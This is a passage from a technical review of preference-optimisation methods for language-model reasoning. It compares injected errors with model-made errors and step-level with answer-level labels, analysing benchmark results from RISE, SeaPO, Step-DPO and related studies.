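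That appendix also tests longer preference pairs. The chosen response contains all the remaining steps, and the rejected response contains the corrupted step followed by the original later steps, so the error does not propagate. Accuracy fell from 58.30 to 57.01. We would expect a drop if repeating correct text after an error causes likelihood displacement, but a difference of 17 questions is within the sampling error.

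Three alternatives to DPO did worse on the same pairs, even after separate tuning. IPO scored 56.40 on GSM8K. KTO, which learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad, scored 54.59, about the same as the original model. ORPO, which combines fine-tuning with preference training and needs no reference model, scored 55.42, very close to the score for fine-tuning alone. ORPO's best learning rate was only $10^{-8}$, so training may hardly have changed the model. The comparison gives a reason to try DPO first, but it covers only one model and one dataset, so it cannot establish a general ranking.

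All these scores are very low by later standards. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from later in 2024, and it scored 91.8% on GSM8K before any further training. Their method uses less obvious errors.

### Errors written by the model being trained

The method of Xu and colleagues, RISE, starts by sampling five solutions from the model for each of about 9,000 problems. When some solutions reach the right answer and others don't, it takes one of each as a whole-solution pair. The same model then edits the steps of the correct solution one at a time. For each step, a prompt asks for one of five types of error:

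- a wrong calculation;
- a wrong number or symbol substituted into an expression;
- a missing term;
- two terms in the wrong order;
- a wrong operator.

Each edit changes around ten tokens. A filter discards the edited step if it is too far from the original in edit distance, which is based on the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. No check confirms that the edited step is wrong. The researchers argue that any change to a number or symbol disrupts a correct solution, but swapping two terms in a sum leaves the solution correct.

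Training compares the sampled solutions as wholes and the edited steps one at a time. It uses one edited step per problem for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The loss also includes RISE's likelihood term to guard against likelihood displacement.

RISE raised the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH from 52.2% to 59.9%. The same model trained with Step-DPO, which needed GPT-4 to annotate its data, scored 55.8%. The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, suggest that the injected errors account for only a small part of the improvement.

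| Training of Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the same chosen solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 |
| DPO, sampled pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| DPO, edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| Both kinds of pair, without the likelihood term | 88.2 | 59.4 |
| Both kinds of pair, with the likelihood term | 88.4 | 59.9 |

Ordinary DPO on sampled pairs gave 6.0 of the 7.7 points gained on MATH, and adding edited pairs gave the other 1.7. The edited pairs did nearly as well alone, so they are a reasonable substitute when sampled mistakes are scarce, but the model does not seem to learn much from them that it cannot learn from sampled pairs.

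Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone did better than DPO on sampled pairs. The full method beat fine-tuning by only 0.8 points on MATH. The test has 5,000 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 points. The full method's advantage over DPO on sampled pairs is probably real, but its lead over fine-tuning may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other tasks, from 21.5% to 12.5% on the individual cells of logic-grid puzzles and from 43.9% to 31.1% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. RISE scored 23.2% and 47.5% on these tasks. DPO on sampled pairs also avoided most of the decline, scoring 20.8% and 45.1%, so the protection comes mainly from preference training and not from the injected errors.

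The combined method adds one edited pair per problem, so the Qwen model trains on twice as many pairs as in the run with sampled pairs alone. A run with two sampled pairs per problem would have shown whether the extra 1.7 points came from the injected errors or from the additional training.

The researchers repeated the comparison on other models and on a second set of 15,000 problems drawn from the GSM8K and MATH training sets.

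| Model | MATH before | DPO, sampled pairs | Edited pairs added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 52.2 | 58.2 | 59.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, second problem set | 52.2 | 57.5 | 58.5 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 49.9 | 51.0 | +1.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 53.6 | 54.2 | 54.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4 | 75.0 | 75.1 | +0.1 |

GSM8K accuracy also rose in all five cases, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Ten small gains out of ten would be surprising if the edited pairs had no effect. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest of these models, the edited pairs added only three correct answers out of 5,000 on MATH. That model scored 74.4% before any of this training, far above the best result for Qwen2-7B, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

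### Which mistakes RISE reduces

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o find and classify the first error in each wrong solution. They checked 50 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 46. On MATH, wrong calculations made up about 60% of Qwen2-7B's errors, and the five injected types together made up about 75%. RISE left fewer errors of these types than ordinary DPO. It also reduced substitution and missing-term errors, which ordinary DPO did not. Other errors, mainly misunderstandings of the problem or a concept, became more common after both kinds of training, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE.

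This pattern is better evidence than the overall scores that injection has a specific effect, because the improvement appears in the kinds of error the method targets. However, GPT-4o's classifications are uncertain. If it misclassifies 8% of errors, misclassification alone could explain a small change in the count for a rare type.

The mix of injected errors also differs from the mix that models produce. The injector picks the type of each edit at random from all five types. Llama-3.1-8B's errors on MATH, however, were 33.5% calculation errors, 28.0% substitutions and 6.5% missing terms, while wrong order and wrong operators together made up only 2.9%.

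Adding more injected errors also does not always help. The Qwen2 model's accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH fell as the number of edited steps per problem increased, while the Llama model did best with three. Xu and colleagues note that Llama's solutions are about three steps longer than Qwen2's, so three edits cover a similar share of each solution. Sampling more solutions per problem brought more problems into the training data but lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed the added problems.

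RISE did not change scores on the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 much harder problems. Qwen2-72B solved 4 problems before and after training, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 7. The researchers suggest that the models fail these problems for deeper reasons than slips in calculation. That is plausible, but each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the test could easily miss a small gain. The larger models had also improved by only 1.0 and 1.4 points on MATH, so there was little reason to expect a visible change on AIME.

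### From mathematics to general instructions

*SeaPO* applies error injection to UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 general prompts with four answers each. The highest-scoring answer serves as the good example, although nobody has verified that it is correct. In the usual recipe, the bad example is one of the other three answers, picked at random. These answers have lower scores, but they may still be right. The SeaPO method instead has the model rewrite the good answer to include an error of one of three types:

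- correctness, such as a false fact or a miscalculation;
- logic, such as a contradiction or an unsupported conclusion;
- hallucination, meaning made-up content.

Some of these errors are obvious. In one example of hallucination, an answer about atoms becomes one about "tiny invisible fairies" and their "fairy theory".

The main experiments use KTO, which trains the model to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely without comparing them directly. Each cell below gives the original model's score, then the score after KTO with the usual bad answers, then the score after KTO with injected errors. The TruthfulQA score is the share of questions on which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than any false one. Of the other five benchmarks, two cover mathematics, and the other three cover general reasoning, programming and factual knowledge.

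| Model | TruthfulQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 36.2 / 38.9 / 55.0 | 62.6 / 62.8 / 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.5 / 31.5 / 39.3 | 53.4 / 51.5 / 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 / 51.0 / 60.2 | 69.7 / 68.7 / 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.5 / 52.0 / 52.5 | 75.6 / 75.8 / 78.3 |

The paper's own average includes two measures from TruthfulQA, which make the overall gains look larger. Llama3-8B improves from 57.3 to 60.9 on that average, but it does worse when TruthfulQA is excluded. Its accuracy falls from 28.0% to 25.8% on MATH, from 75.1% to 72.2% on GSM8K and from 68.5% to 62.9% on general reasoning.

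The three smaller models made large gains on TruthfulQA, but the test measures something close to what the training rewards. The training lowers the probability a model gives to false statements, and the test compares the probabilities of true and false statements. A model could therefore improve on the test without writing fewer false statements in its own answers. The largest Qwen model hardly improved on TruthfulQA but gained about five points each on GSM8K and general reasoning, so the training does not consistently help the same kind of task.

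*SeaPO* reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.2% on MATH and 72.5% on GSM8K before training, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 74.4% and 91.8% for a model of the same name. Different prompts or answer-extraction methods probably explain the gap. After training with injected errors, the *SeaPO* model reached 56.5% on MATH, still far below the score Xu and colleagues measured without training. If *SeaPO*'s test missed many correct answers because of their format, part of the gain could come from a change in how the model presents its answers.

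### Whether the type of error matters

Both RISE and SeaPO include versions in which the prompt asks for an error without naming a type. For RISE, this version scored 59.7% on MATH, almost the same as the 59.9% for a random mixture of the five types. Training mainly on wrong calculations gave 59.0%, on missing terms 58.7% and on wrong substitutions 58.6%. A mixture therefore seems better than concentrating on one type, but getting a mixture may not require a detailed list of types. These differences are small enough that repeating the runs could change the order.

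*SeaPO* tests more combinations, all on Qwen2.5-7B. The average in the last column includes the paper's two TruthfulQA measures.

| Injected errors | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 |
| No type specified | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| Logic | 54.5 | 71.8 | 59.5 | 69.1 |
| Correctness | 54.7 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| Hallucination | 53.7 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
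| Logic and correctness | 52.9 | 79.8 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
| Logic and hallucination | 52.5 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 70.7 |
| All three | 56.5 | 75.4 | 60.2 | 70.2 |

Specifying the error types raised the average score from 68.5 to 70.2, mostly through gains on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. It made no difference on MATH, where injecting errors without specifying their type gave the best score in the table.

The researchers conclude that the most useful errors for a task are the ones models commonly make on it. The GSM8K results don't fit this well. Made-up content helped more than correctness errors, and logic and correctness errors each lowered the score when used alone but raised it by 7.3 points together. These differences are too large to be sampling error on 1,319 questions, but they could reflect variation between training runs or changes in the length and format of the answers. The researchers noticed that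 injecting hallucinations often shortened the text considerably, so a model could learn to avoid short answers as well as false ones.

A separate test varied the severity of errors without specifying their type. The average was 66.4 for minor errors, 67.4 for moderate and 68.5 for major, but only 64.4 when the rewritten answer was almost entirely wrong. On MATH, minor errors did best. It seems sensible to avoid obviously absurd rejected answers, though the success of random digits shows that crude errors can still be useful.

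The size of the model that injected the errors also affected the results. Errors written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an average of 66.4, compared with 70.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model's own errors and 71.0 for those of a 72-billion-parameter model. Methods that have a model corrupt its own answers may therefore work less well for small models. The choice of objective made less difference. DPO averaged 69.4 and KTO 70.2 with injected errors, compared with 64.8 and 65.7 with the original bad answers.

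### Injected errors in the use of tools

Later studies inject errors into traces that record a series of actions or checks. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide how to respond to potentially harmful requests that include an image. Each trace calls a series of "virtual tools", which are named reasoning steps, not external programs. One might check what the image shows, another might infer the user's intent, and a third might decide whether to refuse. Gemini 3.0 Pro generated the good traces.

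The injected errors are of five types. A trace can omit a necessary tool, use an unsuitable one, do something other than what the tool's name suggests, include false content, or break the logical connection between one tool and the next. Gemini first produced 3,000 corrupted traces. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, fine-tuned on those traces, then generated the rejected traces for 18,654 pairs.

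This second stage uses much less compute than asking a large model for every error, but it loses the main advantages of injection. The smaller model is given only the request and the image, not the good trace, and writes a flawed response from scratch. The two traces may therefore differ throughout, and the location and type of the error are no longer known. The description of the pipeline includes no check that each new trace is wrong.

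GPT-5-mini graded the trained models on five safety benchmarks. The table shows the average percentage of the 3-billion-parameter model's responses that received the highest possible grade.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 45.0 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.9 | 50.4 | 58.0 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 70.8 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO | 81.7 | 65.6 | 76.5 |
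| Fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO | 84.4 | 71.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning produced most of the rise in the reasoning grade, presumably because it taught the model to write these traces. DPO added 4.9 to 7.6 points on the three measures when it was the last stage, and 2.4 to 5.5 points when GRPO followed. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved at every stage, reaching 86.3% for safety, 80.8% for helpfulness and 85.3% for reasoning.

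None of the ablations isolates the effect of the injected errors. They vary which tools the traces include and how GRPO rewards the model, but no run replaces the corrupted traces with the model's own mistakes. The DPO stage also introduces three times as many good traces as the fine-tuning stage, and no run fine-tunes on those extra traces, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from the good examples or from the contrast with bad ones.

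In *LiteSearch-VL*, Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026) trained small Qwen3-VL models on recorded runs by a stronger system to answer questions about images by searching the web. Starting from the correct action at each step, GPT-5 wrote an alternative with one of five faults: answering too early, choosing the wrong tool, writing a vague search query, repeating a search or ignoring the image. A program then checked each alternative. For example, an action labelled as using the wrong tool had to use a different tool from the original. An early audit found problems in 54% of a fixed sample. After two additions to the prompt, the audit found none.

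DPO on about 234,000 training pairs produced only small gains. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 28.4% to 29.4% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 29.0% to 30.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and the confidence intervals before and after DPO overlapped. The larger model left 76 fewer of the 1,240 questions unanswered but got only six more right. The largest improvement on a single benchmark, 8.5 points, came from five questions out of 59. Khaki and colleagues describe DPO as a refinement of fine-tuning, which had taken the smaller model from almost no usable answers to 28.4% accuracy. They needed a lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ than usual because standard settings made the smaller model collapse early in training.

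### What these experiments can isolate

A benchmark gain reflects the whole training recipe, which may include new problems, better correct traces and several training stages. *Long Listening Thoughts* (Kim, Yang et al., 2026) improved Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by 5.4 to 7.0 points on three audio reasoning tests. A language model wrote the rejected traces, with errors a person might make in hearing or interpreting a detail. But the recipe also added detailed descriptions of the recordings, harder questions and long traces in which the model checks its work, and it used 1.6 million traces in total.

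Some of its pairs are meant to teach recovery from an error. In these pairs, the rejected response is a wrong trace, and the chosen response is the same trace followed by a correction. Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning on these corrected traces hurt general reasoning, since it also teaches the model to write the mistake. The overall scores do not show how much these pairs contributed.

To isolate the effect of injection, an experiment would have to change only the rejected traces and keep the prompts, chosen traces and amount of training the same. The main comparison in *SeaPO* comes closest, but some of the answers it replaces may have been correct, so its advantage could come from having rejected answers that are reliably wrong, whatever the kind of error. RISE adds injected pairs to sampled ones, so its comparison also changes the amount of training. The random-digit experiment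 has a fine-tuning baseline with the same correct steps, but the rejected steps generated by other models also contain random digits. None of these experiments can show whether models learn more from an injected error than from a natural one of the same kind.

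## Experiments comparing step-level with answer-level preferences

A direct test of the value of locating an error would take one set of failed solutions, label them once by their answers and once by their first wrong steps, and train the same model on each version. No published comparison isolates the labelling method quite this well. Most also change the text in the pairs, the number of pairs or the amount of sampling used to produce the labels, so a better score for the step-level run can have several causes.

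### Pairs built around the first wrong step

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, build their pairs in three stages. First, the model solves problems with known answers, numbering each step, and the researchers keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer. A person or GPT-4 then finds the first wrong step in each solution, which becomes the rejected step. Finally, the model generates several continuations from the correct steps before the error. If a continuation reaches the right answer, its first step becomes the chosen step. A person or GPT-4 may need to check the chosen step as well, because a right answer can follow a wrong step.

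Training on about 10,000 step-level preference pairs raised accuracy on MATH from 61.7% to 64.7% for a fine-tuned Qwen2-72B and from 56.9% to 59.5% for a fine-tuned Llama-3-70B. Models with 7 billion parameters gained 1.0 to 1.5 points. Lai and colleagues suspect that larger models have more untapped ability after fine-tuning. Gains on GSM8K never exceeded 1.6 points. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one 72-billion-parameter model went from one correct answer to three, and another went from five to four.

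These gains come from the whole recipe. To isolate the effect of comparing steps instead of whole answers, the researchers also trained each of two models with ordinary DPO and with Step-DPO, using 5,000 examples each time. On MATH, Step-DPO scored 55.8% against DPO's 55.0% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, and 64.1% against 62.5% with the 72-billion-parameter one. The larger gap is probably real, but the smaller one could be due to sampling error.

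Both runs used the same starting model and number of examples, but they differed in the text compared and the labels required. Ordinary DPO compares complete solutions and needs only a final-answer check, while Step-DPO compares single steps and needs a reader to find the error. Lai and colleagues attribute Step-DPO's gain to the fact that ordinary DPO rejects correct early steps along with the error. In a pair made by error injection, both solutions share those steps, so they cancel in the loss and the gain may not carry over.

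### How much depends on the baseline

In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four models, including the same fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, using problems from the dataset that Lai and colleagues released. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

| Starting model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
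| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Ordinary DPO lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 33.9 points here (the paper misprints the drop as 23.9), whereas Lai and colleagues had measured a gain of 0.2. The model's GSM8K score also fell, from 88.3% to 27.3%. Failing to learn where its errors are would not explain such a large loss in grade-school arithmetic, so the huge gap between the two methods mostly reflects unstable training. The choice of $\beta$ may explain the collapse. Xu and colleagues report 0.05 for preference training, while Lai and colleagues used 0.4 or 0.5 for Step-DPO. A lower $\beta$ lets a model drift much further from its reference before the loss levels off.

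Compared with the starting model, which is a safer baseline, Step-DPO raised the accuracy of the two stronger models by about a point, much as in the original paper, and did little for the other two. On two harder test sets, of 385 and 272 problems, it lowered accuracy in five of eight cases, though most of those drops were under two points and could be noise.

In a chosen solution, Full-Step-DPO multiplies the gradient of step $i$, whose PRM score is $r_i$, by the weight

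$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}},$$

and in a rejected solution the sign of $\gamma$ changes, so that the lowest-scoring steps receive the most weight. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and the main experiments set $\gamma$ to 0.5. The heaviest step in a solution can therefore count at most $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times as much as the lightest. That is a gentle tilt towards the suspect steps and a long way from singling out the first error.

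The weights add up to 1 for each solution, so a ten-step solution has the same total weight as a five-step one. Xu and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to ordinary DPO when $\gamma$ is 0, but each solution's gradient would still be divided by its number of steps. Some of the improvement over ordinary DPO could come from this averaging, since it stops long rejected solutions from dominating the update. However, an intermediate $\gamma$ worked best in their experiments, which suggests that the scores also contribute.

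Those scores rest entirely on final answers, so training can be step-level without any individually labelled steps. To save computation, Xu and colleagues label every step in a solution as good if its final answer is correct and bad if it is wrong, then train the PRM on 32 solutions per problem. The PRM can learn which steps tend to appear in failed solutions, but the labels don't show where any particular solution failed. In a related test, checking each step with further continuations changed the results by only about a point and took much more computation.

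### Who writes the correct step

Lai and colleagues also varied the source of the chosen step. Qwen2-7B's score on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.8% with steps it had sampled itself, and to 55.1% with corrections by GPT-4. The gap between the two sources is 35 questions out of 5,000, which is within sampling error. In the abstract, they also claim that self-generated data works better than human-written data, but this experiment compared it only with GPT-4's.

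Their explanation is that the model gives its own wording a much higher probability than GPT-4's, and that a very low starting probability is hard to raise through training. The *Full-Step-DPO* results fit this explanation. Full-Step-DPO beat Step-DPO by 1.6 and 3.2 points on the Mistral and Llama models, for which the Step-DPO pairs came from other models. It led by only 0.3 and 0.5 points on the two models that Lai and colleagues had trained.

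Better evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Setlur, Garg and colleagues, in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on correct solutions to synthetic problems. Training on solutions sampled from a fine-tuned version of that model worked about as well as training on twice as many from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The base model also assigned them higher probability, so fitting them required less memorisation. These results suggest that template traces are somewhat less useful because they don't resemble the model's own writing.

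### Solutions that start to fail after a set step

*Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids searching for the error by generating one after a known step. It takes a solution that reaches the right answer, keeps the steps up to a random point, and has the model continue from there at a raised temperature until a continuation ends in a wrong answer. The shared steps move into the prompt, the rest of the original solution becomes the chosen response, and the failed continuation becomes the rejected one.

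Temperature controls how often the model picks low-probability tokens. If a correct operator has a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, a temperature of 1.4 raises the wrong one's probability to 0.17. Starting at a high temperature tended to produce garbled text, so the researchers begin at 1.1 and add 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4.

This method places the error less precisely than injection does. The wrong answer shows that there is a mistake somewhere after the chosen point, but the next few steps may still be correct. The steps before that point are only as reliable as the original solution, which the pipeline checks by its answer and by searching for words such as "error" and "apologies". A hand check of 87 solutions found mistakes in only 2 of 369 steps, so the shared openings are probably correct.

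Training mixes these pairs with about 13,000 ordinary ones, in which both solutions are complete attempts. The model learns the general form of a solution from the ordinary pairs and the individual steps from the others. Lu and colleagues report that the mixture consistently beat ordinary DPO when training started from three fine-tuned models, some of which wrote code as part of their solutions. A 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model trained this way reached 88.5% on GSM8K and 58.1% on MATH. Each comparison uses the same starting model for both methods, but it isolates the effect of the step-controlled pairs only if the ordinary run also has as many pairs, because adding data can help by itself.

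Lu and colleagues also examined how each trained model assigns credit. A model that has learned to detect a mistake should give a low implicit reward ($\beta$ times the log-ratio) to the wrong step but not to the correct steps around it. They conclude that their method identifies errors effectively. The analysis is qualitative, so it illustrates the intended mechanism but does not show how often it works.

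### Credit from sampled continuations

The first error isn't always the step that matters most, because a model can recover from a wrong step or get stuck after a valid one. Setlur and colleagues judge a step by its effect on the chance of success. They sample a wrong solution from the fine-tuned model and look for its "first pit", the earliest step after which the model's continuations are expected to fail.

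Their comparison with ordinary DPO is unusually well controlled, because both versions use the same kind of chosen solution and draw the rejected one from the same fine-tuned model. Ordinary DPO rejects the complete wrong solution, while per-step DPO rejects only the part up to and including the pit. As the number of synthetic problems grew, ordinary DPO largely stopped improving, but per-step DPO kept improving. This is good evidence for cutting off rejected solutions after the pit, at least when they are the model's own.

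The theory behind it uses the advantage of each step:

$$A_t = P(\text{correct} \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_t) - P(\text{correct} \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

In the pen problem, suppose the model has an 80% chance of reaching the correct answer after working out that there are 72 pens, and a 5% chance after adding 2 instead of multiplying. The step with the wrong operator then has an advantage of −0.75. Taking 25% of the wrong price leaves the chance near 5%, so that step has an advantage of about 0, although labelling by the final answer would mark both steps as equally bad.

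In the researchers' analysis, a partial solution's value depends on the best of several continuations, which picks out the steps from which the model can't recover. If a step lowers the success rate per attempt from 80% to 30%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts falls only from nearly 100% to 83%. If the rate drops to 1%, the chance falls to 5%.

Setlur and colleagues show that per-step DPO on suitably built pairs is equivalent to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from each of its own steps in proportion to the step's advantage, or how much it helped. Fine-tuning on correct solutions instead gives every step equal credit. Per-step DPO needs no separate reward model, but the equivalence relies on good estimates of the advantages, which require sampling many continuations.

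The "eight-fold" in the paper's full title compares per-step DPO with training on correct solutions only, not with ordinary DPO. Per-step DPO performed as well as the researchers would expect from training on eight times as much correct data. They estimate that test error falls with the amount of data $D$ roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, so eight times the data removes only about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

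Part of the benefit comes from undoing a side effect of fine-tuning on solutions with correct answers. Suppose a solution to the pen problem includes the line "6 + 2 = 8", never uses the result and still ends at 108. An answer check accepts it, and fine-tuning then makes the pointless line more likely in other problems, where it could lead to errors. When Setlur and colleagues kept 8,000 or 16,000 problems fixed and added self-generated correct solutions, up to 128,000, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it fell. They attribute this to irrelevant or wrong steps in solutions with correct answers. Contrasting good and bad steps can teach the model to stop producing such steps. Chosen traces from a sound template don't contain stray steps, so training on injected pairs probably brings less of this benefit.

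### Step preferences and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checked answers has become the usual way to train reasoning models, so it is a more demanding baseline than ordinary DPO. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) compares DPO, Step-DPO and GRPO on three models. All three methods use the same fine-tuning data and the same pool of problems for further training. The fine-tuning data consists of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which often run to thousands of tokens.

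Their step pairs need no human or stronger model to find the error. The model writes alternative next steps from the same opening, and repeated continuations from each step give an estimate of its chance of leading to the right answer. A weighting scheme reduces the computation this takes. A pair enters the training data if the logarithms of the two chances differ by more than 0.4, meaning the better step is at least about 1.5 times as likely to succeed. If the estimate were a simple count of successes among eight continuations for each step, six successes against four would just qualify, and chance could easily produce that difference.

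The table shows average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and logic. The last column adds a second component, described below.

| Model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | Multi-level Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 66.1 |

Step-DPO beat ordinary DPO by 5.8 to 7.5 points, several times the margin that Lai and colleagues found, possibly because the solutions were long. A wrong final answer gives little information about a trace of several thousand tokens, and Xiong and colleagues found that the position of the first error varied widely.

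However, the step-level run also checked many more answers. It needed at least 64 partial solutions per problem in each round (four steps, at least two alternatives per step and eight continuations per alternative), while ordinary DPO used four complete solutions. Because the two runs used the same problems but different amounts of sampling, the comparison can't show that step labels are a better use of the same computation.

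Step-DPO and GRPO performed about equally, with average differences of less than a point. GRPO did better on MATH500 for all three models, and Step-DPO did slightly better on AIME 2024 for the two larger ones. But because of memory limits, the researchers capped GRPO's solutions at 4,096 tokens, compared with 8,192 for the preference methods and 16,384 in the final tests. A solution that needed 6,000 tokens would have earned no reward, which probably held GRPO back on the hardest problems. The result supports step preferences as a practical choice on limited hardware, but doesn't establish that they match reinforcement learning when both can use full-length solutions.

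The multi-level version beat GRPO by about six points, but it also has a planner, a small add-on to the model that writes a short description of each step before the main model carries it out. On Llama, the planner raised the average by 7.0 points with Step-DPO and by 3.7 points with ordinary DPO. GRPO had no planner, so the gap doesn't show that step preferences are the better training signal. With the planner in place, replacing ordinary DPO with Step-DPO added 10.8 points, but Step-DPO again used more sampling.

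Developers can also combine preference optimisation with reinforcement learning. When Lai and colleagues applied Step-DPO to a DeepSeekMath model already trained with reinforcement learning, its MATH score rose from 51.7% to 53.2%. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) builds preferences into reinforcement learning itself. It compares each solution with its group, as GRPO does, but also compares solutions in pairs and adds a DPO-like term that favours the one with the higher reward. A group of eight can supply up to 28 pairs without extra sampling.

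Three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters were each trained on GSM8K problems with and without the extra term. Accuracy on GSM8K itself changed by only 0.2 points either way, but the average over six other mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.5 to 2.0 points. Several of those benchmarks are small, and the best strength for the extra term varied with the model and the test.

These pairs rank complete solutions, so the gain is not evidence about step labels, and Yari and Koto list the lack of step-level credit as a limitation. The solutions in a pair may not even differ in correctness, because the reward also covers format and how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Still, the extra term seems to have changed where solutions failed. An analysis of first errors on one benchmark, using labels proposed by GPT-5 and audited by hand, found fewer failures at the start and end of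 the solution. Training can therefore produce such a shift without locating any errors.

### Gains from pairs with the wrong answers

The most serious challenge to answer labels came in April 2026, in *Decomposing the Delta*. Lee, Zhou and colleagues had Nemotron-4B solve 3,500 problems and paired its solutions in all four ways: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. They then trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on each type of pair, keeping the problems and both models the same throughout.

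The untrained model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics, and training on any of the sets raised this to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The set that preferred right solutions to wrong ones gave the highest average, and the set that preferred some wrong solutions to others gave the lowest, so the labels had some effect. But the gap is only 1.1 points and the average includes several small benchmarks, so another training run might change the order. On science and other technical questions, models trained on the two sets that rejected wrong solutions scored 57.3% and 57.1%, and those trained on the two that rejected right solutions scored 56.7% and 56.6%.

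Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal must lie in the quality of the reasoning. The pairs that prefer a wrong answer to a right one make this harder to accept. Solutions with right answers usually contain better reasoning too, so most of these pairs should also favour the worse reasoning. If training on them still helps, some of the gain probably has nothing to do with the quality of either solution. It might come from a change in length or format, or from moving the model away from text written by a weaker model.

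Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence against relying on answer checks. They paired solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model called s1 with solutions by its 3-billion-parameter version, and labelled the larger model's as preferred without checking any answers. DPO on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B about as much as DPO on checked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. Fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions alone made Nemotron-8B worse, so a model can learn something from the contrast between two weak solutions that it can't learn by imitating the better one.

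To find out what such a contrast contains, the researchers had GPT-OSS-120B rate solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- factuality, or using the values and conditions given in the problem;
- strategy coherence, or having a sensible overall plan;
- step coherence, or having each step follow from the one before;
- computational precision;
- signal-to-noise, or avoiding irrelevant and repeated work.

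From 16,500 pairs that set a 32-billion-parameter s1 model against the 3-billion-parameter one, one experiment selected those with the largest gap on each of five rated qualities. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently, giving the best or nearly the best results across most subset sizes and types of test. On hard mathematics, training on 5,000 selected pairs came within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set. The natural control would be 5,000 random pairs, which might score about as well because the gains from DPO tend to level off as data grows. The five ratings also tend to rise together. A pair with a large gap in step coherence may also have a large gap in factuality or precision, so the experiment can't show that the model learns coherence itself.

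These results weaken the case for answer labels because useful pairs can exist without them, but they don't show that labelling the first error helps. The judge gave each solution one score for step coherence and didn't have to identify the faulty step. Training then used ordinary DPO on whole solutions, with no error marked and no shared opening. A direct test would use these pairs in two otherwise identical training runs and supply the location of the first error in only one.

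The selection rule also suits error injection poorly. A judge of step coherence might score a trace with one propagated error only slightly below the original, because its later steps still follow from one another. Choosing the pairs with the largest score gap would then favour solutions that differ throughout and discard most of the single-step edits that make injected errors easy to locate.

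## Experiments comparing injected errors with errors models make themselves

Injected errors are easy to produce, have a known location and type, and can include mistakes that a model makes too rarely to sample. The argument for using natural errors is that they are the mistakes the model has to stop making.

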